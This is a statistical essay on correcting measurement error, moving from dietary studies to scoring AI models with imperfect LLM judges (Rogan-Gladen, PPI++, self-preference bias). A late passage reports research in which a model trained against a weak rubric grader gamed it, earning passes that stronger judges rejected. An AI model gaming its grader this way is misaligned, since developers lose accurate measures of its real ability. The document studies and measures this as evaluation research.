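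Rosner and colleagues concluded from the saturated fat result that measurement error could not explain the failure to find a substantial positive association with breast cancer. The correction moved the estimate further from a harmful effect, but it also raised the upper limit of the confidence interval from a 6% increase in risk per 10 g to a 20% increase. The corrected interval therefore rules out less than the uncorrected one seemed to.

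If the error is classical, researchers can also estimate λ by repeating the same measurement instead of using a better one. The two errors are independent, so the covariance of the two measurements is var(x), and regressing the second measurement on the first gives a slope of λ. *Correction of Logistic Regression Relative Risk Estimates and Confidence Intervals* (Rosner, Spiegelman and Willett, 1992) used this approach for heart disease in the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running study of residents of a Massachusetts town. The analysis included 1,731 men followed for 10 years, 1,346 of whom had repeat measurements from two earlier examinations.

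Correction raised the odds ratio between the highest and lowest fifths of men from 2.2 to 2.9 for cholesterol and from 2.8 to 3.8 for systolic blood pressure. The odds ratio for body mass index, which has little error, stayed at 1.6. The odds ratio for age fell from 4.3 to 3.8, although age has no meaningful error. Blood pressure and cholesterol tend to rise with age, so the naive odds ratio for age probably included part of their effect.

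Repeated measurements cannot reveal an error that a person makes every time. If people always leave out snacks, their answers will be consistent and the estimate of λ will be too high. Estimating λ from repeated measurements is therefore safer for blood pressure than for food questionnaires.

### When the assumptions fail

Regression calibration requires non-differential error, meaning that once the true exposure is known, the reported exposure gives no further information about the outcome. Suppose fat has no effect on a disease, but patients overstate how much fat they used to eat. The naive slope will be positive, and with a λ of 0.5 the correction will double it. A validation study of healthy people would not reveal the problem. Keogh and White describe two methods that can handle differential error, moment reconstruction and multiple imputation, but both need information on how the error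 differs between patients and healthy people.

The calibration equation must also have the right form. If the error were Berkson, the naive slope in the salt example would already be correct, and dividing it by 0.5 would wrongly double it from 1 to 2. The National Cancer Institute warns that a badly wrong error model can leave an estimate more biased than no correction at all. It also advises researchers to include every confounder from the main regression in the calibration equation, since the predicted intakes would otherwise mix the effect of diet with that of age or smoking.

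With logistic regression the correction is only approximate, and it works best when the disease is rare and the effect and the measurement error are small. In simulations by Rosner and colleagues, it performed well for true odds ratios up to 3. The pharmacy data did not fit these conditions well, because 17% of participants in the main study had had a fever and the error grew with the number of drugs mixed. Spiegelman and Valanis therefore preferred a maximum-likelihood method, which let them choose an error model to fit the data but required custom programming. The best correction for curved relations is less settled. Thiébaut, Perperoglou and colleagues (2026) have designed a blinded comparison of the candidates in *Methods for Adjusting for Covariate Measurement Error in Flexible Modeling*.

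The correction also assumes that the λ from the validation study applies to the main study, which is called transportability. This assumption can fail even when people misreport in the same way in both studies, because λ also depends on how much true intake varies. Suppose the true slope is 1 and the error variance is 1 in both studies, but the variance of true salt intake is 1 in the validation study and 3 in the main study. Then λ is 0.5 in the validation study and 0.75 in the main study. The naive slope will be about 0.75, and dividing it by 0.5 will give a corrected slope of about 1.5, with an interval of about 1.18 to 1.82 that excludes the true slope.

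The error variance often carries over from the validation study to the main study better than λ does. In this example, the researchers could subtract the validation study's error variance, 1, from the variance of the reports in the main study, 4. That leaves a variance of 3 for true intake and gives the right λ, 3/4. Drawing the validation participants at random from the main study avoids the problem.

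Spiegelman and Valanis point out that researchers can choose validation participants by reported exposure rather than at random, as long as the choice does not also depend on true exposure among people who reported the same exposure. Their own validation participants reported mixing 9 to 117 drugs a week, while reports in the main study ranged from 0 to 1,666. At the high end, the correction therefore extends a straight line far beyond the range of the diary data used to fit it.

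### Why the correction does not restore statistical power

The corrected estimate uses the same reports as the naive one, so it cannot contain more information about the effect. The test of no effect stays the same when λ is known and usually becomes weaker when researchers estimate λ. In the salt example, the ratio of the slope to its standard error falls from 11.5 to 7.6. Regression calibration raised the P value for the pharmacy staff from 0.01 to 0.02, and in the sodium study the lower confidence limit for the odds ratio fell from 1.00 to 0.99. A reader who saw only the corrected sodium result might conclude that there was no evidence of an effect, although the correction added only uncertainty about the effect's size.

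Recovering statistical power requires new information about each person's exposure. Enhanced regression calibration adds predictors of true intake to the calibration equation, such as a biomarker or a second questionnaire. An added predictor must be unrelated to the outcome once true intake and the confounders are known. If adding one raised the share of variation in true salt intake that the equation explains from 50% to 70%, the interval calculated by treating the equation as known would narrow from 0.83 to 1.17 to about 0.87 to 1.13. The National Cancer Institute notes that researchers seldom have such a measurement and encourages them to plan for one when they design a study.

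## Correcting one model's score for an imperfect grader

Regression calibration replaces each error-prone measurement with the expected true value given that measurement. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 grades 100 of a model's answers, 50 of which are correct. The judge passes 45 of the correct answers and 10 of the incorrect ones. So 45 of the 55 passed answers are correct (82%), and so are 5 of the 45 failed answers (11%). If the evaluator counts each pass as 0.82 and each fail as 0.11, the average is 0.50, which is the true score.

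The same 82% and 11% give the wrong result for a different model. If a stronger model truly answers 80% of the questions correctly, the judge passes 76 of every 100 answers, and the replacement gives 0.76 × 0.82 + 0.24 × 0.11 = 0.65 instead of 0.80. The judge is just as accurate as before, but the 82% and the 11% depend on the share of answers that are correct, which is what the evaluator is trying to find out.

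Leaving the marks uncorrected doesn't solve the problem either, because this grader gives the first model 55% instead of 50%, even if its error rates are the same for every model. The usual correction for a yes/no outcome starts from the grader's sensitivity, the share of correct answers it marks correct, and its specificity, the share of incorrect answers it marks incorrect. Because each rate is calculated separately, within correct or incorrect answers, both can stay the same when the share of correct answers changes.

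### From the observed score to the true score

Let θ be the model's true score, q₁ the grader's sensitivity and q₀ its specificity. The grader passes a share q₁ of the correct answers and a share 1 − q₀ of the incorrect ones, so the expected observed score is

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Since J = q₁ + q₀ − 1, this is the same as p = (1 − q₀) + Jθ, and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / J

In the example, the corrected score is (0.55 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70 = 0.50. The formula subtracts the 20 points that a model with no correct answers would receive, then divides by J to undo the shrinkage.

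This formula is called the Rogan-Gladen estimate. Rogan and Gladen proposed it for medical tests in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), where they showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease. Lee and colleagues apply the formula to AI judges.

The formula is undefined when J is zero, and it can also give impossible results. A grader with a specificity of 0.8 should pass at least about 20% of any model's answers. If it passed only 15%, the corrected score would be −7%. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* simulated about a million data sets, and 4% of the estimates fell outside the range from 0 to 1. Chance can cause this, but so can error rates that do not apply to the data. The paper suggests that it may be better not to correct until the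 analyst has ruled out the second cause.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

If the evaluator knew the error rates exactly, the interval would need no more than the same formula applied to both of its ends. With 1,000 answers, the naive interval of 0.52 to 0.58 would become 0.46 to 0.54. In practice, the evaluator estimates the error rates from a calibration set, in which people have labelled m₁ correct answers and m₀ incorrect ones. The delta method then gives the variance of the corrected score:

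var(θ) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

With 100 labelled answers of each kind, the terms in the square brackets are:

| Source of uncertainty | Term | Value | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | p(1 − p)/n | 0.000248 | 28% |
| Estimated specificity | (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ | 0.000400 | 46% |
| Estimated sensitivity | θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ | 0.000225 | 26% |

They add up to 0.000873. Dividing by J², or 0.49, gives a variance of 0.00178 and a standard error of 0.042, so the corrected interval is 0.42 to 0.58. It is 2.7 times as wide as the naive interval, which would contain the true score in about 11% of repeated studies.

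The question term is the square of the ordinary benchmark error bar. Specificity affects only the incorrect answers, so a 1-point error in it changes the expected score by 1 − θ points, and the formula squares this factor because it works with variances. Labels on incorrect answers therefore matter more than labels on correct answers for a weak model, and less for a strong one.

Adding questions narrows the interval only up to a point. Even if the judge marked an unlimited number of answers, the interval would still be 0.43 to 0.57, because the error rates would remain uncertain.

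Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give a medical example in which a small validation study makes the corrected estimate imprecise. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Correcting for the test's sensitivity of 0.941 and specificity of 0.969 lowers the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About 80% of the corrected estimate's variance comes from uncertainty in the specificity, which the validation study measured in only 32 uninfected people. Edwards and colleagues suggest that a lack of suitable information about sensitivity and specificity may be the main reason epidemiologists rarely use the correction.

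### Intervals for small calibration sets

The variance formula is an approximation that works poorly with few labels. If a judge happened to reject all 10 answers labelled incorrect, its estimated specificity would be 1 and the specificity term in the formula would be zero, as if we were certain that the judge never passes an incorrect answer. In the simulations of screening tests, the interval based on Rogan and Gladen's variance formula had coverage well below 95%, as did three other intervals that treat sensitivity and specificity as known.

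Lang and Reiczigel published a better interval in *Preventive Veterinary Medicine* in 2014. It adds one right and one wrong mark to each group of labelled answers, so 10 out of 10 becomes 11 out of 12. It also adds about two passes and two fails to the main score and shifts the centre of the interval slightly. With 100 labels of each kind, the interval in the example hardly changes, going from 0.42–0.58 to 0.41–0.58. With 10 of each kind and the same estimated error rates, it widens from 0.27–0.73 to 0.22–0.78. In the screening-test simulations, its coverage was close to 95% and sometimes a little higher. A Bayesian interval, which starts from a probability distribution for each unknown and updates it with the data, did about equally well.

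Lee and colleagues use the Lang-Reiczigel interval. In their simulations of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the interval's coverage with 200 labels was close to 95% at all 21 true scores. They also tested it on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two anonymous models' answers. They used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and estimated how often each of six models wins. With a random 10% of the votes as the calibration set, coverage ranged from 95% to 99% over 100 random splits. The average interval was 18 to 27 points wide, depending on the model.

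An evaluator who can choose how many labelled answers of each kind to collect can narrow the interval. Lee and colleagues show that for a fairly accurate judge the best ratio is roughly

m₀/m₁ = (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁)]

For the same judge and a model with a true score of 0.20, this means 141 incorrect answers and 59 correct ones out of 200. The margin of error falls to 11.6 points, from 13.2 with an even split. The evaluator can get rough values for q₀ and q₁ from a pilot set of, for example, 10 correct and 10 incorrect answers. Unless a stock of labelled answers already exists, the evaluator may have to label extra answers and discard some to reach the right ratio, because nobody knows whether an answer is correct before labelling it.

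The bootstrap is more flexible when the data come in groups. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares human and AI reviews of scientific papers, using an AI classifier to decide which of 65,704 pairs from different reviewers were similar. The classifier had a sensitivity of 61/70 and a specificity of 91/94. To calculate the confidence interval, the analysts drew 82 papers at random with replacement, drew new values for both error rates, applied the Rogan-Gladen formula, and repeated this 10,000 times. Drawing whole papers accounts for the relationship between pairs from the same paper, as Miller's grouped standard errors do for questions about the same passage.

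### When human labels alone are enough

The evaluator in the example has human labels for 200 answers. If those answers are a random sample of the model's answers, the share that people marked correct is already an estimate of the true score. Its 95% interval is 0.43 to 0.57, narrower than the Rogan-Gladen interval of 0.42 to 0.58, which uses the same 200 labels plus 1,000 judged answers.

Lee and colleagues work out when the Rogan-Gladen estimate is more precise than human labels alone, assuming the judge can mark an unlimited number of answers at no cost. If sensitivity and specificity are equal and the true score is 0.50, both must be above about 0.85 (J above 0.71). The requirement is stricter for true scores near 0 or 1. With both at 0.9, the judge improves precision for true scores between 0.17 and 0.83.

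Few judges meet this standard on hard tasks. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, on Chatbot Arena votes. None met it, although the stronger judges came closer. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, where the judges agreed with people more often, GPT-4.1-mini met it when estimating GPT-4's win rate.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to judges, because the Rogan-Gladen estimate uses the labelled answers only to estimate the judge's error rates, and not as direct evidence of the model's score.

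### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to reduce their sampling error. The version called PPI++, by Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, has a tuning weight, t. For a benchmark score, the estimate is

human score on labelled answers + t × (judge's score on unlabelled answers − judge's score on labelled answers)

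Suppose people mark 53% of the 200 labelled answers correct. The judge passes 57% of those 200, but only 55% of the 1,000 unlabelled answers. The model apparently did slightly better on the labelled answers than on the rest, so the estimate should come down. With t = 0.59, it falls from 53% to 51.8%.

If the evaluator chose the labelled answers at random, the judge's expected score is the same on both groups. The difference between them is then zero on average, however biased the judge is, so a fixed t adds no bias. With t = 0 the estimate is the human average alone, and with t = 1 it is the original form of PPI. PPI++ estimates from the data the t that gives the smallest variance, which for right-or-wrong marks is

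t = n/(n + m) × θ(1 − θ)J / [p(1 − p)]

where m is the number of labelled answers and n the number of unlabelled ones. A judge with a J of zero gets a weight of zero. Angelopoulos and colleagues report that tuning is essentially never worse than using the labels alone or the original PPI.

The table compares the methods in the running example, which has 200 randomly chosen answers with human labels and 1,000 marked only by the judge. The last column gives the number of human labels that would produce an equally precise estimate on their own.

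| Method | 95% interval | Equivalent human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.52 to 0.58 | (biased) |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.42 to 0.58 | 140 |
| Human labels alone | 0.43 to 0.57 | 200 |
| PPI, t = 1 | 0.44 to 0.56 | 254 |
| PPI++, t = 0.59 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 340 |

With right-or-wrong marks, PPI++ is as precise as an average of the Rogan-Gladen estimate and the score from human labels alone, weighted by their precision. Its figure is therefore the sum of the figures for those two methods. This follows from the large-sample variance formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026). In dietary studies, efficient regression calibration also averages two estimates weighted by their precision.

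Chen and colleagues prove that no estimator of this type is more precise than PPI++ for right-or-wrong marks when the evaluator chooses the labelled answers at random. They also prove that even the original PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen for any imperfect judge that does better than chance. Maximum likelihood, which fits the true score and both error rates to all the data at once, is as precise as PPI++ in large samples.

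### What happens as the judge gets worse

The advantage of PPI++ grows as J falls. The next table gives margins of error in points, again for a true score of 0.50, 200 random labels and 1,000 other answers, but with equal sensitivity and specificity.

| J | Rogan-Gladen | PPI | PPI++ | Human labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 6.9 |
| 0.8 | 6.5 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| 0.6 | 10.6 | 6.9 | 5.8 | 6.9 |
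| 0.4 | 17.7 | 8.2 | 6.5 | 6.9 |
| 0.2 | 37.3 | 9.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

The Rogan-Gladen estimate divides by J, so a small J magnifies any error in the numerator. PPI++ instead uses J in the weight it gives the judge's scores, so a poor judge has little influence and the interval approaches the one from human labels alone.

Simulations by Chen and colleagues agree with this. They generated data sets of 2,000 answers with true scores from 0.1 to 0.9, judge sensitivity and specificity between 0.6 and 0.8, and human labels on 1%, 5% or 10% of the answers. Naive 90% intervals often contained the true score far less than 90% of the time, while the corrected methods were generally close to 90%. When labels were few and the judge was poor, Rogan-Gladen intervals were so wide that they tended to contain the true score more than 90% of the time. With sensitivity and specificity both at 0.6, they were about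 ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals. The PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those from the original PPI.

Chen and colleagues also used Chatbot Arena votes on Claude Opus 4 against three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They had 414 to 494 votes per pair and treated 10% of them as labelled. The estimated J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. Over 1,000 random splits, the corrected 90% intervals had these average widths:

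| Method | Width of 90% interval |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| PPI | 0.35 to 0.44 |
| PPI++ | 0.27 to 0.30 |

The Rogan-Gladen interval contained the true win rate every time, but it is almost useless because it covers three quarters of the possible range. For some combinations of judge and models, the naive interval never contained the true win rate. PPI++ clearly performed best of the corrected methods, but the ordinary formula would give an interval only about 0.24 to 0.26 wide from 41 to 49 human votes alone. The judges therefore added little or nothing to the human votes in this test.

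J varies between academic subjects as well as between judges. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured it on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark covering many subjects. Gemma 4 31B had a J of 0.67 when it marked Qwen 2.5 7B's mathematics answers. Mistral Large had a J of only 0.09 when it marked Gemma 3 12B's biology answers, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.25. When the interval for J includes zero, the Rogan-Gladen estimate has no reliable limits, just as a corrected dietary slope has none when λ might be zero. Fiedler recommends checking J before relying on any corrected score and, when J is low, treating all the estimates with more caution instead of simply switching to another method.

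### Scores with more than two grades

Many judges give a grade, such as 1 to 5, instead of a pass or fail. The Rogan-Gladen method extends to this case by replacing sensitivity and specificity with a table that shows, for each correct grade, how often the judge gives each possible grade. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 papers on a six-point scale, with a judge that favoured the middle grades. The judge gave "weak accept" to about 312 papers, although only 250 deserved it. The correction brought the estimate down to 265, but raised its standard error from 2 papers to 12. A scale with more grades has more table entries to estimate, so the evaluator needs enough labels for every grade and may have to merge rare grades.

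PPI++ works unchanged with grades and continuous scores, but it is no longer always the most precise method. Chen and colleagues found that when the relation between the judge's grade and the true score was curved, PPI++ intervals kept the right coverage, but a method that estimated the average true score separately for each grade gave narrower intervals.

### When the correction adds error

An older objection comes from Greiner (2003), in *A decision criterion for the application of the Rogan-Gladen estimator*, a paper for a veterinary epidemiology symposium. Fiedler reports Greiner's finding that a corrected estimate can have a larger mean squared error than the naive one. Mean squared error, the average squared distance from the true value, equals the variance plus the square of the bias. The correction reduces the bias but increases the variance, so the mean squared error can rise or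 fall.

The next table shows the root mean squared error, in points, for the judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 on a test of 1,000 answers.

| True score | Human labels | Naive | Rogan-Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| 0.50 | 200 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| 0.67 | 200 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 2.6 |

With 100 labels, the Rogan-Gladen correction slightly increases the typical error. When the true score is 0.67, both corrections increase it, because this judge's two kinds of mistake cancel out at that score and the naive score is unbiased.

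Lee and colleagues found a similar effect when they ranked the six Chatbot Arena models with GPT-4.1 as the judge. When they used 10% of the human votes for calibration, the uncorrected scores gave the same order as the human votes in 86% of random splits, and the corrected scores did so in only 46%. When they used 40%, the corrected scores matched the human order more often than the uncorrected scores, in 75% of splits compared with 61%.

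Greiner's objection is a good reason to use more labels or PPI++, but a weak reason to report the naive interval. Evaluators don't know the true score, so they can't tell whether the judge's mistakes cancel out. If the mistakes don't cancel out, a larger test makes the naive interval more misleading. With 10,000 answers and a true score of 0.50, the interval would run from 0.54 to 0.56.

### Calibrating on one set of answers and scoring another

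PPI++ needs labelled answers that are representative of the answers it scores, whereas Rogan-Gladen needs only the judge's error rates to be the same on both sets. This difference matters when evaluators reuse an old calibration set. Suppose 75% of the labelled answers are correct, the model under test has a true score of 0.50, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are 0.9 and 0.8 on both sets. The Rogan-Gladen estimate is still centred on 0.50, but the original PPI would give about 0.58 and PPI++ about 0.65. PPI++ does worse than the original PPI because it gives more weight to the average of the human labels, which comes from the old answers.

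Lee and colleagues show this in simulations that fix the true score of the test answers at 0.5 and vary that of the labelled answers from 0.25 to 0.75. Only the Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed unbiased throughout, which is their main reason for preferring it despite its wider intervals. The problem does not arise when the evaluator can label a random sample of the model's own answers, and PPI++ is then the better choice.

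The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the calibration set and the test set, which can be false. A judge might pass incorrect answers more often when they are long, so its specificity would be lower on a test with longer answers. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates separately for short and long answers in that case. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a maximum-likelihood method that can also let the judge's error rates differ between groups of answers. In the study of AI reviewers, the calibration set contained no pairs of human reviews, and the analysts say it is plausible but untested that the classifier's error rates apply to such pairs. An evaluator who calibrates a judge on one AI model's answers and then uses it to score another model similarly assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for both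 models.

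## Correcting the gain between two models

If a judge makes the same mistakes on two models' answers, the gain of one model over the other is easier to correct than either model's score. Each observed score equals (1 − q₀) + Jθ, and the first part disappears when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other:

observed gain = J × true gain

This is the closest counterpart to attenuation in a dietary study, with J in the place of λ.

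### Equal error rates shrink the gain

Suppose model A has a true score of 0.50 and model B a true score of 0.60, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 for both models' answers. The judge passes 55% of A's answers and 62% of B's. J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) is 0.7, so a true gain of 10 points is measured as 7.

A poor judge makes the measured gain much smaller than the true gain. *Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*, from the AICET project at the National University of Singapore, tested 14 models as judges of feedback that the same models had written on 366 faulty Python programs. The judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. That puts J at about 0.2, so a true gain of 10 points would be measured as about 2 points.

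The next table gives the gain between A and B in points, with 95% intervals. The correction divides the measured gain by a J estimated from 100 correct and 100 incorrect labelled answers.

| Answers per model | Naive | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7 (2.7 to 11.3) | 10 (3.7 to 16.3) |
| 10,000 | 7 (5.6 to 8.4) | 10 (7.6 to 12.4) |

With 1,000 answers per model, this naive interval still contains the true gain, as would about 72% of such intervals. With 10,000 answers, only about 1% would contain it.

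The variance of the corrected gain follows the regression calibration formula, with J in place of λ. With 1,000 answers per model, uncertainty from the 200 labels accounts for only 5% of this variance, compared with 72% for a single score. The share is smaller because an error in the estimated specificity shifts both models' corrected scores in the same direction, so most of it cancels in the gain. This may seem to justify labeling one model's answers and using the resulting J for every comparison.

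The naive test of "no difference" also remains valid, as it does for a dietary slope, because a true gain of zero multiplied by J is still zero. But the test loses power. Here, 1,000 judged answers per model give about as much information about the gain as 500 perfectly marked ones.

Clinical trials have the same structure, with the treatment as the 0/1 variable. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* (Cappelleri and Chambers, 2021) reanalysed a trial of sildenafil in which a questionnaire classified 48% of treated men and 14% of the placebo group as having normal erectile function. The questionnaire's J was 0.85, so the corrected difference is about 40 points instead of 34 (the paper gives 41, from rounded percentages). On a second outcome, the questionnaire had a sensitivity of 0.74 but classified 76% of the treated men as improved, and the correction produced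 116.5 improved men out of 112. The sensitivity may have differed between the treated men and the people in the validation study.

### Unequal error rates create a gain

Suppose A and B are equally good, with true scores of 50%. The judge's sensitivity is 0.9 on both, but its specificity is 0.8 on A's answers and 0.7 on B's, so the judge passes 55% of A's answers and 60% of B's. With 1,000 answers each, the evaluator would typically report that B leads by 5 points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 9.3).

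An evaluator who has labelled only A's answers would then divide by 0.7 and report a lead of 7 points (0.9 to 13.4). The correction cannot distinguish a real gain from a false one, so it enlarges both. The false part of the observed gap is

θ × (q₁ for B − q₁ for A) + (1 − θ) × (q₀ for A − q₀ for B)

where θ is B's true score and q₁ is the sensitivity. A correction based on A's labels divides this by A's J. The result is equivalent to a bias formula that Fiedler derives.

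Under this formula, two models can have the same J and still show a false gap. A judge that is more lenient to B might have a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 on B, but 0.85 for both on A. J is then 0.70 for both models, yet B gets a false lead of 5 points whatever the true score.

Nab, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Measurement error in continuous endpoints in randomised trials*, compared the two kinds of error in simulations based on a trial of iron supplements, with a true effect on haemoglobin of 6.9 g/L. When they inflated the measurements by 5% in both groups and added noise, the average estimate was 7.2 and the false positive rate stayed at 5%. When they inflated only the treated group's measurements, the average estimate was 13.3 and the false positive rate rose to 48%.

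### Why a judge's error rates differ between models

Developers often use a judge from the same family as one of the models they are comparing. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured how this affects false passes. They asked 12 judges whether each output met each requirement, using tasks where a program can check the answer. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, most judges were more likely to pass a failure in their own code than in an unrelated model's. For GPT-5 the ratio was 20 (17 to 25). When they compared code that was about equally hard to judge, the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups.

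The problem may be smaller in points than the ratio suggests, since GPT-5 marked 97% of all the tests correctly. The results were weaker on IFEval, a test of following instructions, where 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1 but only two significantly so. HealthBench, a medical benchmark, had no objective truth to check against, so Pombal and colleagues compared each judge with a majority vote of five. GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of about 4 points, and the largest bonus was nearly 11. The two Llama judges were less likely to overrate their own answers than those of others.

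Newer models show the same tendency. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers with the authorship hidden. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. The judges therefore differ, but the study cannot show which of them is right because it did not compare their rankings with doctors' own.

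*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) used human judgments on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. Ten of 12 model judges favoured longer answers more often than people did, and judges showed self-preference in nine of 12 pairings with a model from their own family.

A judge may favour its own family because the text is familiar. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open models in a design where no judge saw its own output. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for others mostly measured which family wrote better answers (a correlation of 0.95), so the paper compared different judges on the same family's answers. Support was 3.4 to 8.4 points higher when the judge came from that family. Text from its own family was also easier for a judge to predict, and adjusting for this reduced the family effect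 by 61%.

If style is the cause, hiding the author's name will not remove the bias. Ansari and colleagues found self-preference even when names were hidden, and revealing the names reduced it slightly. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged selections from a shared list of story constraints, which have no writing style. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know the source. Names are still worth hiding, because labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score even when the label was false.

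A judge's error rates can also differ between models without any self-preference. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, altered a fact in a set of source passages and had three models answer questions from the altered text. The same three models then checked the answers against the original passages. A judge caught planted errors in its own model's answers about as often as the other judges did (a difference of −0.5 points, −2.7 to 1.7). But all three judges caught more planted errors in Gemini 3.5 Flash's answers than in GPT-5.4's, by 4 to 8 points. At a true score of 0.50, that difference in specificity would give GPT-5.4 a false lead of 2 to 4 points.

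Models can also differ in the kinds of mistake they make. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) reports that judges' apparent preference for models from their own family disappeared after accounting for the type of fault. Even without this favouritism, a model whose mistakes are mostly of a type that judges miss will still get too high a score. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that judges of AI agents treated longer and more complex sequences of actions as evidence of success, whatever the outcome. An agent that takes more steps but succeeds no more often could therefore appear to have improved.

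The difference is likely to be largest when a developer trains a model against a grader and then uses the same grader to measure the improvement. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to satisfy lists of criteria, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. They then had three stronger judges recheck the criteria that the model had newly begun to pass. On medical questions, all three judges rejected 39% of the new passes early in training and 65% by the end. On science questions, the share rose from 63% to 75%. With a stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

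On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak grader improved until step 200, then lost a quarter of that gain by step 450, while the training grader's scores kept rising. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a fixed bias shifts a judge's whole curve by a constant, so it cannot make one judge's scores rise while another's fall.

### Shared and separate calibration

Shared calibration estimates the judge's error rates on one model's answers and applies them to another's. Fiedler compared it with separate calibration for each model. The first comparison used simulations with a true gain of 5 points and equal sensitivity and specificity.

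In one set of simulations, Fiedler kept J 0.05 higher for model B than for model A and varied the overall level of J. The naive estimate was only slightly biased when J was high. The shared correction had coverage below 95% even at moderate J and did worse as J fell, because dividing by a small J magnifies the mismatch. Separate Rogan-Gladen corrections avoided much of this bias but had high variance. PPI++, which relies on each model's own human labels, had coverage near 95% throughout.

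In the other set, J was 0.3 for model A and 0 to 0.3 higher for model B. Even when J was the same for both models, the naive estimate was badly biased, recovering only 30% of the true gain. The bias of the shared correction grew with the difference in J, and at a difference of 0.3 it had a larger bias and lower coverage than the naive estimate. This is still a fairly mild test, because sensitivity and specificity rise together and their effects on the gap partly cancel.

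Fiedler then compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Fiedler checked their decisions against the answer key, so a judge that rejected poor reasoning behind a lucky correct answer counted as wrong. This may partly explain the low values of J. Fiedler used a random third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing.

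The table shows Gemma 3's lead in points, with Mistral Large as the judge. The last column gives the number of intervals that contained the true gain across all eight comparisons, one for each of the two judges in biology, mathematics, law and engineering.

| Method | Biology | Mathematics | Contained the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| True gain | +4.8 | +0.3 | |
| Naive | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | 2 of 8 |
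| Shared correction | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | 2 of 8 |
| Separate corrections, twice the labels | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | 8 of 8 |
| PPI++, same number of labels as shared | +14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | 7 of 8 |
| PPI++, twice the labels | +14.2 (9.0 to 19.5) | −0.7 (−5.0 to 3.4) | 6 of 8 |

In biology, Gemma 3 was the better model, but the naive estimate put it well behind Qwen 2.5. Mistral Large marked 99% of Qwen 2.5's correct answers as correct but only 75% of Gemma 3's, which alone lowered Gemma 3's score by about 18 points. The shared correction then divided the naive gap of −12.7 by Qwen 2.5's J of 0.38, widening it to −33.0. Both intervals exclude zero, so a reader would have confidently concluded that Qwen 2.5 was better. Gemma 4 31B gave similar results, even though it comes from the same family as Gemma 3.

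Correcting each model separately removed the confident error but left an interval more than 100 points wide, because J for Gemma 3 was only 0.09. PPI++ put the right model ahead but overstated its lead, and three of its four biology intervals lay entirely above the true value. Because J is so low, PPI++ gives the judge's marks on Gemma 3 a weight of only about 0.05, so its estimate of 81% is close to Gemma 3's score on the labelled questions. The true score on the other questions was 77%. All four PPI++ estimates in biology come from the same random split, so some of their error probably comes from the same unlucky selection of labelled questions.

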